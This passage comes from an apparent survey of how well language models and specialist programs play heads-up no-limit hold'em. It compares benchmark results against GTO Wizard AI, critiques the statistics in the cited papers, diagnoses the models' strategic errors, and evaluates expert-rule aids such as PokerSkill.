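Where a paper gives a standard error, the table shows 1.96 times that value. Provost and colleagues don't say what the ±41 on their result means, but Li and colleagues treat it as a standard error, so the table shows 1.96 times 41.

AlphaHoldem's interval looks too narrow. It implies that single-hand results had a spread of about 2,600 mbb, while Supremus's single-hand results against the same opponent had a spread of about 17,000 mbb. Zhao and colleagues describe no correction for luck that could explain the difference. They also write that AlphaHoldem beat their copy of DeepStack with statistical significance, but the margin was 17 ± 22, an interval that includes zero.

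Even without sampling error, simple addition would not give a trustworthy estimate of Libratus's lead over Slumbot (75 to 87 mbb/hand by this method) or GTO Wizard AI's lead over Libratus (107 to 119 mbb/hand).

### Why the margins do not add up

The bluffing game from the first section is enough to break the arithmetic. Let each pair of players meet twice, swapping seats, and measure the margin by how much more one player earns as the bettor than the other does. All four of these players bet every unbeatable hand:

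- A never bluffs and never calls.
- B always bluffs and never calls.
- C always bluffs and always calls.
- D never bluffs and always calls.

B beats A by 50 chips, because B bluffs and A never bluffs or calls. C beats B by 50, because C calls every time, including when B bluffs. C and A draw, each earning 100 as the bettor, although adding the two margins would give C a win by 100. D beats C by 50 and A beats D by 50, so the results form a cycle. An equilibrium player would draw with all four.

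Real poker programs give similarly inconsistent results. ReBeL's margin over Slumbot was 36 mbb/hand larger than its margin over Baby Tartanian8, while Modicum's was 5 mbb/hand larger. If margins were additive, both differences would equal Baby Tartanian8's margin over Slumbot. The two differences are 31 mbb/hand apart, about three and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though Slumbot may have changed between the two tests.

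Whether Libratus or ReBeL scores higher also depends on the opponent. Against Baby Tartanian8, Libratus won 63 and ReBeL won 9. Against Dong Kim, who had the best result of the four professionals in the 2017 match, Libratus won 29 and ReBeL won 165. The results against Kim are much noisier, with standard errors of 78 for Libratus and 69 for ReBeL, so they can't establish that ReBeL is the better program against people.

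The programs may beat one another in a circle. Local best response, the test that won thousands of mbb/hand from the 2016 Slumbot, lost 536 mbb/hand to the DeepStack copy made by Zarick and colleagues, and that copy lost 63 mbb/hand to the later Slumbot. This evidence is only suggestive, because the loss to Slumbot is just 1.6 standard errors from zero and local best response was allowed only to fold or call against the DeepStack copy.

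The two copies of DeepStack are a further warning, because the one built by Zarick and colleagues lost 63 to Slumbot and the one built by Zhao and colleagues won 103. Zhao and colleagues say that their result is similar to that of Zarick and colleagues and confirms that they rebuilt DeepStack correctly. But Zarick and colleagues beat Slumbot with a different program, Supremus.

The Slumbot match shows that GTO Wizard AI is much better than a program that won the competition, which is enough to make it a demanding opponent for a language model. Provost and colleagues conclude from the match that GTO Wizard AI is the strongest no-limit hold'em program, but the result can't support that. Supremus did almost as well against Slumbot, and the gap of 18 mbb/hand is less than a third of its standard error. A large win over Slumbot may also depend partly on bet sizes that Slumbot handles badly.

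### The benchmark

GTO Wizard sells study tools to poker players, and GTO Wizard AI is the engine behind them. Unlike Slumbot, it computes its strategy during play. It learned from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play. The benchmark uses only the heads-up game with stacks of 200 big blinds, the format Libratus played, though the engine can also handle other stack sizes, tournaments and tables with more than two players.

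Each model played 5,000 hands, scored with AIVAT. The prompt described it as an expert player whose only goal was to maximize its expected value against a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium. At every turn, the model received its cards, the community cards, the pot, both stacks, the legal actions, the permitted bet sizes and a coded record of the betting. It had to reply with an action, an amount if it was betting, and one or two sentences of explanation.

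Li and colleagues later tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against the same opponent, also for at least 5,000 hands each, using their own generic poker instruction. An asterisk marks these results below.

| Player | Result (mbb/hand) | Standard error | Cost of 5,000 hands (dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning* | −132 | 25 | about 1,500 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 | 30 | 1,041 |
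| Claude Opus 4.7* | −170 | 28 | about 350 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 | 37 | 1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −182 | 39 | 288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | 44 | 323 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −223 | 51 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −301 | 39 | 177 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | 23 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −392 | 49 | 123 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 | 64 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −575 | 69 | not given |
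| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 | 77 | 612 |
| GPT-4o | −609 | 76 | 34 |
| *Always folds* | −646 | 17 | |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −1,079 | 91 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | 131 | 403 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −1,897 | 153 | 3 |
| *Always checks or calls* | −2,410 | 134 | |
| *Acts at random* | −2,849 | 151 | |
| *Always goes all-in* | −3,806 | 22 | |

The player who always folds loses 646, rather than the 750 it would lose by folding immediately, because it checks when there is no bet to fold to and GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.

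Every model loses by more than sampling error can explain. Even GPT-5.5's result is more than five standard errors below zero. Among the top seven entries, though, no gap is statistically significant. Li and colleagues see a possible paradox in GPT-5.4 doing worse than GPT-5.3, and suggest that deeper reasoning may give a model more considerations than it can rank. But the two scores differ by only 18, with a standard error of about 48, so the difference may be due to chance. There is stronger evidence for the gap between these seven entries and the Gemini models. GPT-5.3 scored 148 higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of almost four standard errors.

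GPT-4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano all lost more chips than they would have by folding every hand. Grok 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did about as well as folding. Reasoning before each action cut GPT-5.4's loss from 575 to 178 at the highest setting.

Two of the models that lost to GTO Wizard AI after the correction for luck had finished ahead in chips. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 at its highest setting won 290 mbb/hand, or about 1,450 big blinds over the 5,000 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6 won 209 mbb/hand. Luck on this scale is not surprising. If the hands varied as much as those in DeepStack's match did before correction, the standard error over 5,000 hands would be about 340 mbb/hand.

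### Cost and running time

Provost and colleagues spent $5,208 and 1,930 hours of running time on 14 entries. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting accounted for more than a third of the money and about a third of the time (636 hours). It used more than seven and a half minutes and 38 cents per hand, compared with 14 seconds and about one and a half cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Li and colleagues put the cost at about 30 cents a hand for GPT-5.5 and 7 cents for the Claude models. They don't separate unaided play from play with PokerSkill, their system of expert rules, so these two costs in the table are rough.

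Spending more did not reliably lead to better play. GPT-5.3 at its second-highest setting scored about the same as GPT-5.4 at its highest, for less than a sixth of the price. Grok 4 cost more than any Claude or Gemini model and lost far more than any of them.

Five thousand hands are enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but ranking the leaders would be expensive. The measured gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 is 28 mbb/hand. If that were the true difference, each model would have to play about 76,000 hands for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At the reported prices, the comparison would cost about $39,000.

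### How bad is a loss of 132?

GPT-5.5's loss of 132 mbb/hand comes to 660 big blinds over 5,000 hands, or a little more than three full stacks. This loss rate is a lower bound on the model's exploitability, even if GTO Wizard AI is further from equilibrium than its makers believe. GPT-5.5's true exploitability could be many times higher, because the benchmark does not detect frequency mistakes.

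Slumbot lost 194 to the same program, so GPT-5.5 and several other models appear to have matched or overtaken the 2018 champion. The comparison is indirect, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Slumbot played its match in 2022, and GTO Wizard has had four years since then to change its program. GPT-5.5's loss differs from Slumbot's by only 1.3 standard errors. A smaller loss to a third player also wouldn't show that GPT-5.5 could beat Slumbot, for the same reason that A and C draw in the bluffing game. A direct match would settle the question, but neither paper reports one between a language model and Slumbot, although Slumbot is open to anyone.

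Provost and colleagues also mention that strong professionals win about 50 mbb/hand. Professionals presumably earn that rate from other people, many of them weaker, and they would probably lose to GTO Wizard AI as well. Comparing their win rate with the models' scores therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is 182 mbb/hand worse than a professional.

Professionals' losses to other strong programs make a better comparison. The four specialists lost 147 to Libratus in the same format. Kim lost 165 to ReBeL over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. Four other professionals lost 10 to AlphaHoldem over 10,000 hands, with a 95% interval of ±65. The best language models, which were not built to play poker, have losses within the range of these results.

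This still doesn't justify calling the language models professional-level players. Libratus and GTO Wizard AI are different programs, and nobody knows how much the specialists who played Libratus would lose to GTO Wizard AI. More importantly, a specialist who plays a language model for a few days can look for predictable habits and exploit them. Provost and colleagues expect the models to be highly vulnerable to this.

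### Checks on the opponent and the scores

The four people who wrote the benchmark paper all work for GTO Wizard, which profits if people believe its program is superhuman and language models can't match it. They describe the program's exploitability as close to zero, but their evidence for its strength is its win over Slumbot. They don't report testing it with local best response, a test that both DeepStack and ReBeL passed.

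The tests by Li, of Tsinghua University, and colleagues are only a partial check on the earlier results. Their findings for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are in line with those results, but GTO Wizard's server dealt the cards, played the opposing hands and calculated the corrected scores. Only GTO Wizard has the action probabilities that AIVAT requires, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores. They can count the chips won and lost, but those totals are far too noisy to confirm the corrected results.

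The two papers also report different errors for some scores. The benchmark paper's main results give ±86 mbb/hand for Claude Opus 4.6 and ±101 for Claude Opus 4.5, while Li and colleagues give ±44 and ±51. The benchmark paper's appendix also lists 44 and 51, and multiplying these by 1.96 gives the larger figures, allowing for rounding. The main results therefore use one label for two measures, standard errors for the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 entries and 95% margins for all the others.

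The paper's main results give GPT-4 an error of ±256, which makes GPT-5.3's score look more than eight times as precise as GPT-4's. GPT-4's standard error is actually 131, so GPT-5.3's score is a little over four times as precise. The paper also gives two scores for GPT-4o, −649 in the main results and −609 in the appendix. Neither problem changes the overall result.

### Models released since June 2026

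GPT-5.6, GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 appear to have no published scores against a near-equilibrium program. The newest results are from tests that Li and colleagues ran in April and May 2026. GTO Wizard promises live rankings on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* and claims there, "Every major LLM benchmarked. None have won." But in June 2026, the page still showed "Coming soon" in place of the scores. The GPT models improved quickly between 2023 and 2026, so the spring results may already understate what the best models can do.

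More recent evidence comes from models playing each other in Kaggle Game Arena. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 28 models at heads-up no-limit hold'em, using data up to 8 October. On a scale that sets the weakest model at zero, GPT-6 Astra is rated 439, GPT-5.6 Sol 417, GPT-5.5 412 and Claude Fable 5.1 379. By the Elo formula, we would expect GPT-6 Astra to beat GPT-5.5 in about 54% of their matches.

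Poker play may have improved considerably since GPT-5.5, even though the ratings differ little. Each match lasts only 100 hands, and the rating records who won, regardless of the margin. An edge of 50 mbb/hand is worth five big blinds over 100 hands, which luck can easily outweigh even when the organizers deal the same cards twice.

GPT-5.5's loss of 132 also can't be used to infer from these ratings how other models would do against GTO Wizard AI, because the result between two language models doesn't reliably predict how each will do against a third. *Game Arena* (2026), an earlier paper on the same series of contests, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 59% of their games, yet against o3, an older OpenAI model, Opus won 48% and Sonnet 50%. GPT-5.2 was the only one of the ten models to come out ahead of every opponent, but this too only ranks it within the group.

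Money is not the main obstacle to better evidence. Plomecka and colleagues report spending 1.44 million dollars on model calls, of which 72.5%, or a little over a million dollars, went to poker. A 100-hand match cost about 35.50 dollars for both models together. At that rate, all 28 models could play 5,000 hands each against a fixed near-equilibrium program for about 25,000 dollars in total, not counting the cost of running the program.

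## Which mistakes make language models lose?

The best language models still lose more than 100 mbb/hand to a near-equilibrium program, and the causes can't be identified from the score alone. To find them, researchers have studied the models' written explanations, charts of the hands they play, and their play in games small enough for a computer to solve.

### Misreading the cards

Poker players write Q9s for a queen and a nine of the same suit ("suited") and Q9o for different suits ("offsuit"). Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, confused the two in about 2% of its hands. The error usually started before the flop and persisted for the rest of the hand. With the ace of hearts and the six of spades, for example, GPT-5.3 gave "strong suited playability" as a reason to raise. All the other language models in the benchmark made such mistakes too.

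The notation probably causes many of them. The benchmark writes that hand as Ah6s, where the final "s" means spades, not suited. Provost and colleagues print five offsuit hands that GPT-5.3 or Claude Opus 4.5 took for suited, and in all five the second card is a spade. If that card's suit made no difference, all five would be spades only about one time in a thousand. Provost and colleagues also report models taking suited hands for offsuit, which the notation doesn't explain.

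These misreadings can't account for much of GPT-5.3's loss of 160 mbb/hand. They occur in 2% of hands, so each would have to cost 8,000 mbb, or eight big blinds, to cause the whole loss, but folding before the flop costs at most one big blind. Even at one big blind each, they would total 20 mbb/hand, an eighth of the loss.

Some misreadings are much worse. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four with 5-4-3-4 on the table, which gave it three fours. It said it held a king and a queen and had "complete air with no pair". (They print a fifth community card, a three, which would make a full house, but the model listed only four.) In Provost and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3 Pro described a flop with two queens of spades, and GPT-4 announced five of a kind with three fives on the table. Provost and colleagues don't report how often such errors occur,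 so the total losses from them are unknown.

### One hand instead of a range

A strong player considers what to do with every hand in their range, so that each action reveals as little as possible. Provost and colleagues conclude that language models instead look for the most profitable play with the two cards they hold.

In one hand, GPT-5.3 was in the big blind with the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, and the small blind raised to 2.25 big blinds. GPT-5.3 correctly wrote that it needed to win about 28% of the time to call, since calling cost 1.25 big blinds and would make a pot of 4.5. It accounted for the wide range of hands the opponent might raise with, and wrote that its own hand could "mix into some 3-bets" (re-raises). It then called, on the grounds that calling had the highest expected value.

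Apart from the suit, which GPT-5.3 misread again, this is competent reasoning about one hand. It leaves out how often GPT-5.3 should re-raise with this hand and which other hands it would re-raise with. An equilibrium strategy mixes two actions only when they earn the same on average, so GPT-5.3 can't work out how often to choose each by looking for the better one.

The written explanations are weak evidence by themselves. The benchmark's prompt asked for only one or two sentences, which leaves little room to discuss ranges. According to *Game Arena*, models in pilot runs often gave no strategic justification unless the prompt asked for one. The hands the models choose to play are better evidence.

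### Too little mixing

Provost and colleagues charted what the models do before the flop with each of the 169 types of starting hand. As the small blind, GPT-5.3 raises and folds at the wrong frequencies. As the big blind facing a raise, it re-raises only with the very best hands and calls with almost all the others. GTO Wizard AI mixes its actions much more.

GPT-5.3's habit gives away information about its cards. Suppose a player re-raises only with a pair of aces, kings or queens, or with an ace and a king. These make up 34 of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards, or 2.6%. After a re-raise, the opponent knows the player has one of those 34, so the opponent can fold almost every hand. If the player also re-raised with 34 weak combinations, half of the re-raises would be weak, and folding so often would lose the opponent money. Calling gives away information too, because a player who only calls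 can't have any of those 34 strong combinations. The opponent can then bet more aggressively in later rounds.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't exploit either pattern. It keeps responding to GPT-5.3's re-raises as if some of them were weak, so it calls and loses to strong hands more often than an observant opponent would.

Provost and colleagues don't say how many hands each chart is based on. If the charts come from the 5,000-hand matches, a given suited hand came up only seven or eight times in each seat. That is too few to tell whether a model always calls with it or re-raises one time in ten. The general pattern across all 169 hand types is much less likely to be due to chance.

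Models also struggle to randomize in tasks without cards. Foster told six models the exact probability with which to choose each of two letters. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the likelier letter every time. GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, when the correct probabilities would have produced about 166. A poker player who always picked the likelier action would never bluff in situations where they meant to bluff one time in ten.

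The models showed a different pattern when they could see their previous choices. When Foster asked Gemma 4 for an even mix, all 48 of its ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. A fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of the 48. Anyone who counted Gemma 4's first nine choices could predict the tenth.

A random-number tool cut the models' average error in carrying out a given mix from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. But a poker player also has to work out the right probabilities, and Foster tested this separately with a lopsided version of matching pennies. The player who wants a match wins a much larger prize for matching on one side than on the other. In equilibrium, this player should still choose each side half the time, because mixing is meant to leave the opponent no profitable reply, and the opponent's prizes have not changed.

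Without the tool, all six models favored the side with the big prize. When that prize was eight times the basic one, they chose that side in 95 to 99.7% of their replies, much like people in an earlier experiment, who chose it 96% of the time. Under Foster's payoffs, an opponent who always chose the other side would earn 30 to 33% more than in equilibrium.

Several of the models worked out the equilibrium but did not follow it. Foster read a sample of replies, including 16 from Gemma 4 and 12 from Qwen3.8. All 28 calculated the right mix and then argued for a single action. One Gemma 4 reply included the justification "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had already found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could derive the right strategy in a similar game but failed to carry it out.

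The models' mistake is picking the same action almost every time. They had to pick one action per request because each request in these experiments was for a single choice.

### Actions that don't follow from the reasoning

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Dai, Lin and colleagues studied models' explanations as well as their results. Eight models, ranging from a small version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and o4-mini, played Leduc poker and limit hold'em. In both variants, they faced three programs trained by reinforcement learning and one that approximates an equilibrium. Each pairing played 50 deals twice, swapping seats the second time, for a total of 100 games.

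All eight models lost to the near-equilibrium program in both games. In limit hold'em, the losses ranged from 57.5 chips for the largest Qwen2.5 model to 323.5 for the smallest. GPT-4o lost 167, more than the 150 it would have lost by folding every hand immediately. Results against the other programs were mixed. GPT-4o won 53 chips from one in Leduc poker and lost 43 to another. The individual figures are unreliable because there were only 100 games per pairing and there are no standard errors, but losses in all 16 matches against near-equilibrium opponents are unlikely to be a coincidence.

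Dai and colleagues identify three recurring flaws in the explanations:

- **Reliance on heuristics:** the model uses a rule of thumb, such as valuing a hand because it contains a face card, instead of working out odds and ranges.
- **Factual misunderstanding:** the model misjudges something basic, such as the strength of its hand.
- **Knowing–doing gap:** the model's action contradicts its own reasoning.

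GPT-4o made the second and third mistakes in a single hand. It was in the small blind with the king of spades and the ten of clubs, and could call one chip to compete for a pot of three. If we ignore later bets, calling is profitable when the hand wins more than 25% of the time, and Dai and colleagues put its chances at about 60%. GPT-4o judged the hand too weak to continue profitably. It then concluded that the best decision was "to call and see the flop", but gave "fold" as its answer.

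To measure how common the flaws are, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 explanations from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means no flaw. These are the results for Leduc poker:

| Model | Principled reasoning | Factual accuracy | Action matches reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
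| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

Every model scored highest in the last column, so actions that contradict the reasoning appear to be the least serious of the three problems. The grades are only rough evidence, partly because GPT-4.1-mini graded its own explanations as well as those of other models. Dai and colleagues validated the grader on 20 good explanations produced with GPT-5, all of which received full marks. This confirms that it gives good reasoning high marks, but doesn't show whether it gives bad reasoning low ones.

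In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) used a calculation instead of a grader. They tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and three other small games. At each decision, the model chose an action and, in a separate query, gave probabilities for what the opponent might be hiding. They then checked whether the action was a best response to those probabilities. The models chose a best response in 39 to 53% of cases, compared with the 36 to 38% expected by chance.

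The same models often failed to respond to the situation. Kingston and colleagues looked at 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which an equilibrium player would vary its actions. In 10 of them, the model's action never changed with the situation. They had turned off random sampling in the models' replies for this test, and such cases became rarer when they allowed a little sampling. The models at the top of the poker benchmark are much larger and may have this problem to a lesser degree.

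A model may contain better information than its statements suggest. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models in an enlarged form of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards. Simple statistical predictors trained on the models' internal activity identified an opponent's hidden card more accurately than the models did when asked directly.

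In a separate experiment with repeated two-choice games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting on the beliefs decoded in this way would raise a model's expected payoff in about 95% of games. They did not make this calculation for poker. The result shows that the researchers could extract the information, but it doesn't prove that the model could have used it.

### Do models apply the wrong concept?

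Li and colleagues suggest that models know the relevant poker concepts but apply the wrong one, which they call the "decision-binding problem". For example, a hand with an ace and no pair may be worth a call after one sequence of bets but not after another. A model may be able to explain both cases but still treat the second like the first when it plays.

As evidence, they note that scores in unaided play do not rise steadily with newer models. But GPT-5.4 lost only slightly more than GPT-5.3, and the difference may be chance. Losses fell with each new version of Claude Opus, although those drops may be chance too. They also suggest that deeper reasoning may make the problem worse, which is hard to reconcile with how much reasoning helped GPT-5.4.

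The hypothesis fits the explanations better than the scores. GPT-5.3 calculated the price of a call correctly and identified re-raising as an option, but it looked for the single best action. PokerSkill, Li and colleagues' system, gives a model the relevant principle at each decision and reduces its losses. However, it also interprets the cards and narrows the choice of actions, so the improvement alone can't confirm the hypothesis.

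### What a fixed opponent can detect

Playing against a fixed equilibrium opponent reveals only the mistakes that lower a model's expected winnings. Folding the king and ten is one such mistake, and so is giving up with three fours because the model misreads the hand as worthless. Misreading a suit doesn't lower expected winnings if the model would have played the hand the same way.

GPT-5.3's habit of re-raising with only its best hands is partly detectable, because calling is an EV mistake with any hand that the equilibrium strategy always re-raises. If the equilibrium strategy sometimes calls and sometimes re-raises with a hand, always calling with it is only a frequency mistake.

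Provost and colleagues infer from the charts and explanations that the models are "likely highly exploitable". No one appears to have published a direct measurement of a language model's exploitability in full no-limit hold'em. Softmax's exploitability scores for Kuhn and Leduc poker don't measure unaided play, because each entrant gives Claude its own written instructions.

Foster's matching pennies experiment comes closest to a direct measurement. He chose the opponent's best fixed reply using half of a model's answers and scored it on the other half, which prevents chance patterns from exaggerating the weakness. Even when the models had the random-number tool, an opponent could earn about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Some of the others seldom used the tool when it mattered. Gemma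 4, for example, used it in only 7% of its decisions in the lopsided versions of the game.

A similar test in Leduc poker would be practical. *StratFormer* (2026) reports 936 distinct situations that players can face in that game, so asking a model for 100 replies in each would take 93,600 queries. The test would give the first clear indication of how much a model can lose through frequency mistakes in a game with cards and betting.

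### Strategy or text interface?

Some of these errors come from the way a test presents the game, most clearly from the suit notation. Dai and colleagues' hold'em prompt also stated that each player receives "exactly one private card", then listed two, so their results may understate the models' ability. To avoid such problems, Game Arena uses the hand-history format of the poker site PokerStars, which probably appears often in models' training data.

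Clearer notation would not prevent every misreading. Dai and colleagues' prompt spelled out the cards as "Two of Clubs" and "Ten of Hearts", but Qwen2.5-3B still called them a suited connector, meaning two cards of the same suit and neighbouring ranks. Qwen2.5-3B is a very small model, though, and stronger ones may benefit more from clearer notation.

Most of the evidence suggests that the leading models lose mainly because of poor strategy. The usual suit errors are too rare and lose too little to explain the models' results. Models also choose predictably in matching pennies, a game that fits into a few lines of text and has no cards to misread. Sobotka and colleagues found that their results held when they changed the labels and the order of information in the prompt.

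The interface can still affect strategy when two actions are equally good. In Foster's symmetric game, when playing as the player who wants a match, all six models chose the first-listed option in at least 96% of their replies. Poker hands that require mixing also involve actions of equal value, so the order in which a prompt lists "call" and "raise" might determine which one a model chooses. Nobody appears to have tested this in hold'em.

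A cleaner experiment would have a program describe the model's hand correctly, for example as "ace-six offsuit, no pair", without offering any advice. Playing 5,000 hands with and without that description against the same near-equilibrium opponent would show roughly how much the model loses by misreading its hand. PokerSkill can't provide this estimate because it adds expert advice at the same time.

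## How much do expert rules, training, solvers and code close the gap?

GPT-5.5 lost 57 mbb/hand to GTO Wizard AI when guided by a library of expert rules, compared with 132 unaided. This appears to be the best published result for a language model against a near-equilibrium program, but the score reflects the rules as well as the model. Researchers have also trained models on solved poker situations, let them consult a solver, and had them write programs that play in their place. Tests of these methods don't measure the original model's unaided strength either.

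### Expert rules

PokerSkill, built by Li and colleagues, puts a conventional program called the context engine between the game and the language model. Before each decision, the engine works out facts that models often get wrong, such as the strength of the hand, whether one more card could complete a straight or a flush, who has been betting, and how large the stacks are relative to the pot. It then picks the matching advice from a library that experienced players wrote.

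The library has five layers. The rules of the game and the reply format apply to every decision. Before the flop, the engine adds one of 12 range tables, which give the frequency of each action for every starting hand. After the flop, it adds general principles and advice for the particular type of hand, community cards and betting sequence. The last layer applies only on the river and covers bluffing and calling possible bluffs. The library has entries for 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting sequences, but the engine gives the model only those that fit the situation.

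A betting budget keeps the play consistent from one round to the next. Each class of hand has an attack budget, which limits how much it can bet, and most have a defence budget, which limits how much it can call. Every bet uses up part of the budget:

remaining budget = starting budget − sum of the weights of the bets so far.

The weight grows with the size of the bet relative to the pot. In Li and colleagues' abridged table, a bet of a third of the pot has a weight of 0.70, a bet of two-thirds has 0.85 and a bet of the full pot has 1.25. A player who makes these three bets on the flop, turn and river uses 2.80 in total. A pair of the highest card on the table, with the best possible side card, starts with an attack budget of 3 in an ordinary pot, enough for all three bets. A pair of the second-highest card starts with at most 1.8, enough for only the first two. The budgets shrink when the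 community cards make a straight or a flush possible.

The engine turns the remaining budget into a short list of reasonable actions, and the language model chooses one. If the model's reply is invalid, which happens in fewer than 0.1% of hands, a final check replaces it with the most conservative option.

### One hand through the system

In the one complete hand that Li and colleagues print, GPT-5.5 was in the big blind with the five and four of clubs. The small blind raised to 2.75 big blinds, and PokerSkill re-raised to 9. The log for this decision gives only the name of the situation, the hand and the explanation "GTO range table", so the re-raise apparently came straight from the table. The table thus supplied the kind of re-raise with a weak hand that GPT-5.3's unaided play lacked.

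The opponent called, and the flop was the seven of spades, six of hearts and jack of clubs. With 4-5-6-7, any three or eight would complete a straight. The engine labelled the hand a strong draw and gave it an attack budget of 5. The only option on the list was a bet of a quarter of the 18-big-blind pot. GPT-5.5 bet 5, and the opponent called.

That bet took 0.45 from the budget, leaving plenty for another. But the turn was a second six, and the list now contained only "check". Both players checked. The river was the nine of hearts, so the draw had missed and GPT-5.5 held nothing. The list now contained a large bluff, a small bet and a check. GPT-5.5 bluffed 21 into a pot of 28, reasoning that the hand could almost never win by checking. The bluff makes money if the opponent folds more than 21/49, or about 43%, of the time.

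GPT-5.5 had a real choice of action only on the river, where it took the first option on the list. A program with no language model would have done the same by default, so GPT-5.5 contributed little more to this hand than the exact bet sizes.

The river prompt also gives the wrong formula for the share of bets that should be bluffs. It divides the bet by the pot plus the bet, which gives one half for a pot-sized bet. The correct share is one third, as in the bluffing game from the first section and another line of the same prompt. The formula actually gives the number of bluffs for each strong hand that bets. Neither line explains how the model can bluff at a given frequency when it has to reply with one action.

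### What the rules gained

The table shows results against GTO Wizard AI in mbb/hand, with standard errors in brackets.

| Player | Unaided | With PokerSkill | Improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 (25) | −57 (21) | 75 (33) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 (44) | −80 (29) | 124 (53) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 (28) | −87 (64) | 83 (70) |
| Rules with no language model | | −132 (19) | |

The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are both about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The GPT-5.5 comparison is cleaner because Li and colleagues measured both the aided and unaided scores. For Claude Opus 4.6, they took the unaided score from Provost and colleagues, who used a different prompt.

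The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 is not statistically significant. Its reported standard error of 64 is two to three times as large as the others, although all the runs had at least 5,000 hands. The figure may actually be a 95% margin, but even then the improvement would fall just short of significance. An appendix also gives a PokerSkill result of −61 ± 66 without naming the model.

The last row of the table is the baseline for judging the language models. Li and colleagues ran the rules alone, always taking the first option on the list, and lost 132 mbb/hand, which is as good as GPT-5.5's unaided result. Adding GPT-5.5 to the rules reduced the loss by 75 mbb/hand, or 2.7 standard errors, so the model seems to choose among the listed options better than a fixed rule does. The two Claude models improved on the rules alone by 52 and 45 mbb/hand, but neither gain is statistically significant.

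Even GPT-5.5's gain depends on how good the default was. Li and colleagues say that the engine does not rank the options on each list, and nothing suggests that the first is usually the best. A program that chose at random, or by a slightly better fixed rule, might also lose less than 132. Such a program would be easy to test, and the result would show how much of the 75 requires a language model.

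The results also don't show which parts of the system help, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the expert system's contribution from that of the model's judgement.

### Is it expert-level play?

The paper's subtitle claims that language models "Can Play Expert-Level Poker without Training or Solvers". The claim about solvers is true only during play, when PokerSkill doesn't run one. Its rules draw on what their authors learned from studying solvers, and its opening tables reflect their knowledge of equilibrium frequencies.

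The "expert-level" claim is harder to defend. Li and colleagues rely mainly on an indirect comparison with Slumbot, which lost 194 mbb/hand to GTO Wizard AI. They report no games between PokerSkill and human experts, and no human expert's score against GTO Wizard AI. A loss of 57 mbb/hand is also slightly more than the 50 that professionals consider a sizable margin. The result does show that GPT-5.5 makes fewer or smaller EV mistakes with expert rules than without them.

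An expert opponent would also look for patterns in PokerSkill's play and exploit them, which GTO Wizard AI never does. These patterns may be easy to find. PokerSkill's instructions include always raising on the river with an unbeatable hand when acting last, and never making a small bet there to win a little from slightly weaker hands. An opponent could learn these rules through play or look them up in the code, which Li and colleagues have released.

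Some EV mistakes also remain. Li and colleagues looked through hands with large losses and found badly chosen bet sizes, hands on the border between two classes, and bets that made sense in one round but led to trouble in the next. The last problem is built into the method, because the budget tracks past bets but doesn't look ahead as a solver does.

### Rules taken from a solver

Wang and colleagues replaced the human experts with a solver. They collected more than 250 million of its decisions in two-player situations after the flop and fitted a decision tree to them. For each new hand, their method finds similar hands that the solver plays differently and turns the difference into a short written rule. A language model reads the rule and estimates how often the solver takes each action.

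Across eight model configurations, the rules cut the average distance from the solver's frequencies from 0.211 to 0.100, where zero is a perfect match. The models also identified the solver's most frequent action 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%. This test detects errors in how often a model chooses each action, which a match against GTO Wizard AI does not.

However, the rules include a lot of help from the solver. The method uses the solver's answer for a hand to choose which comparisons to show the model, although it hides the answer itself. It also relies on the solver's estimates of what each action is worth. The test therefore shows that models can apply a well-chosen hint, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would play without a solver. A model that states the right frequencies must also choose actions at those frequencies, which the models in Foster's experiments often failed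 to do without a random-number tool.

### Training on solved situations

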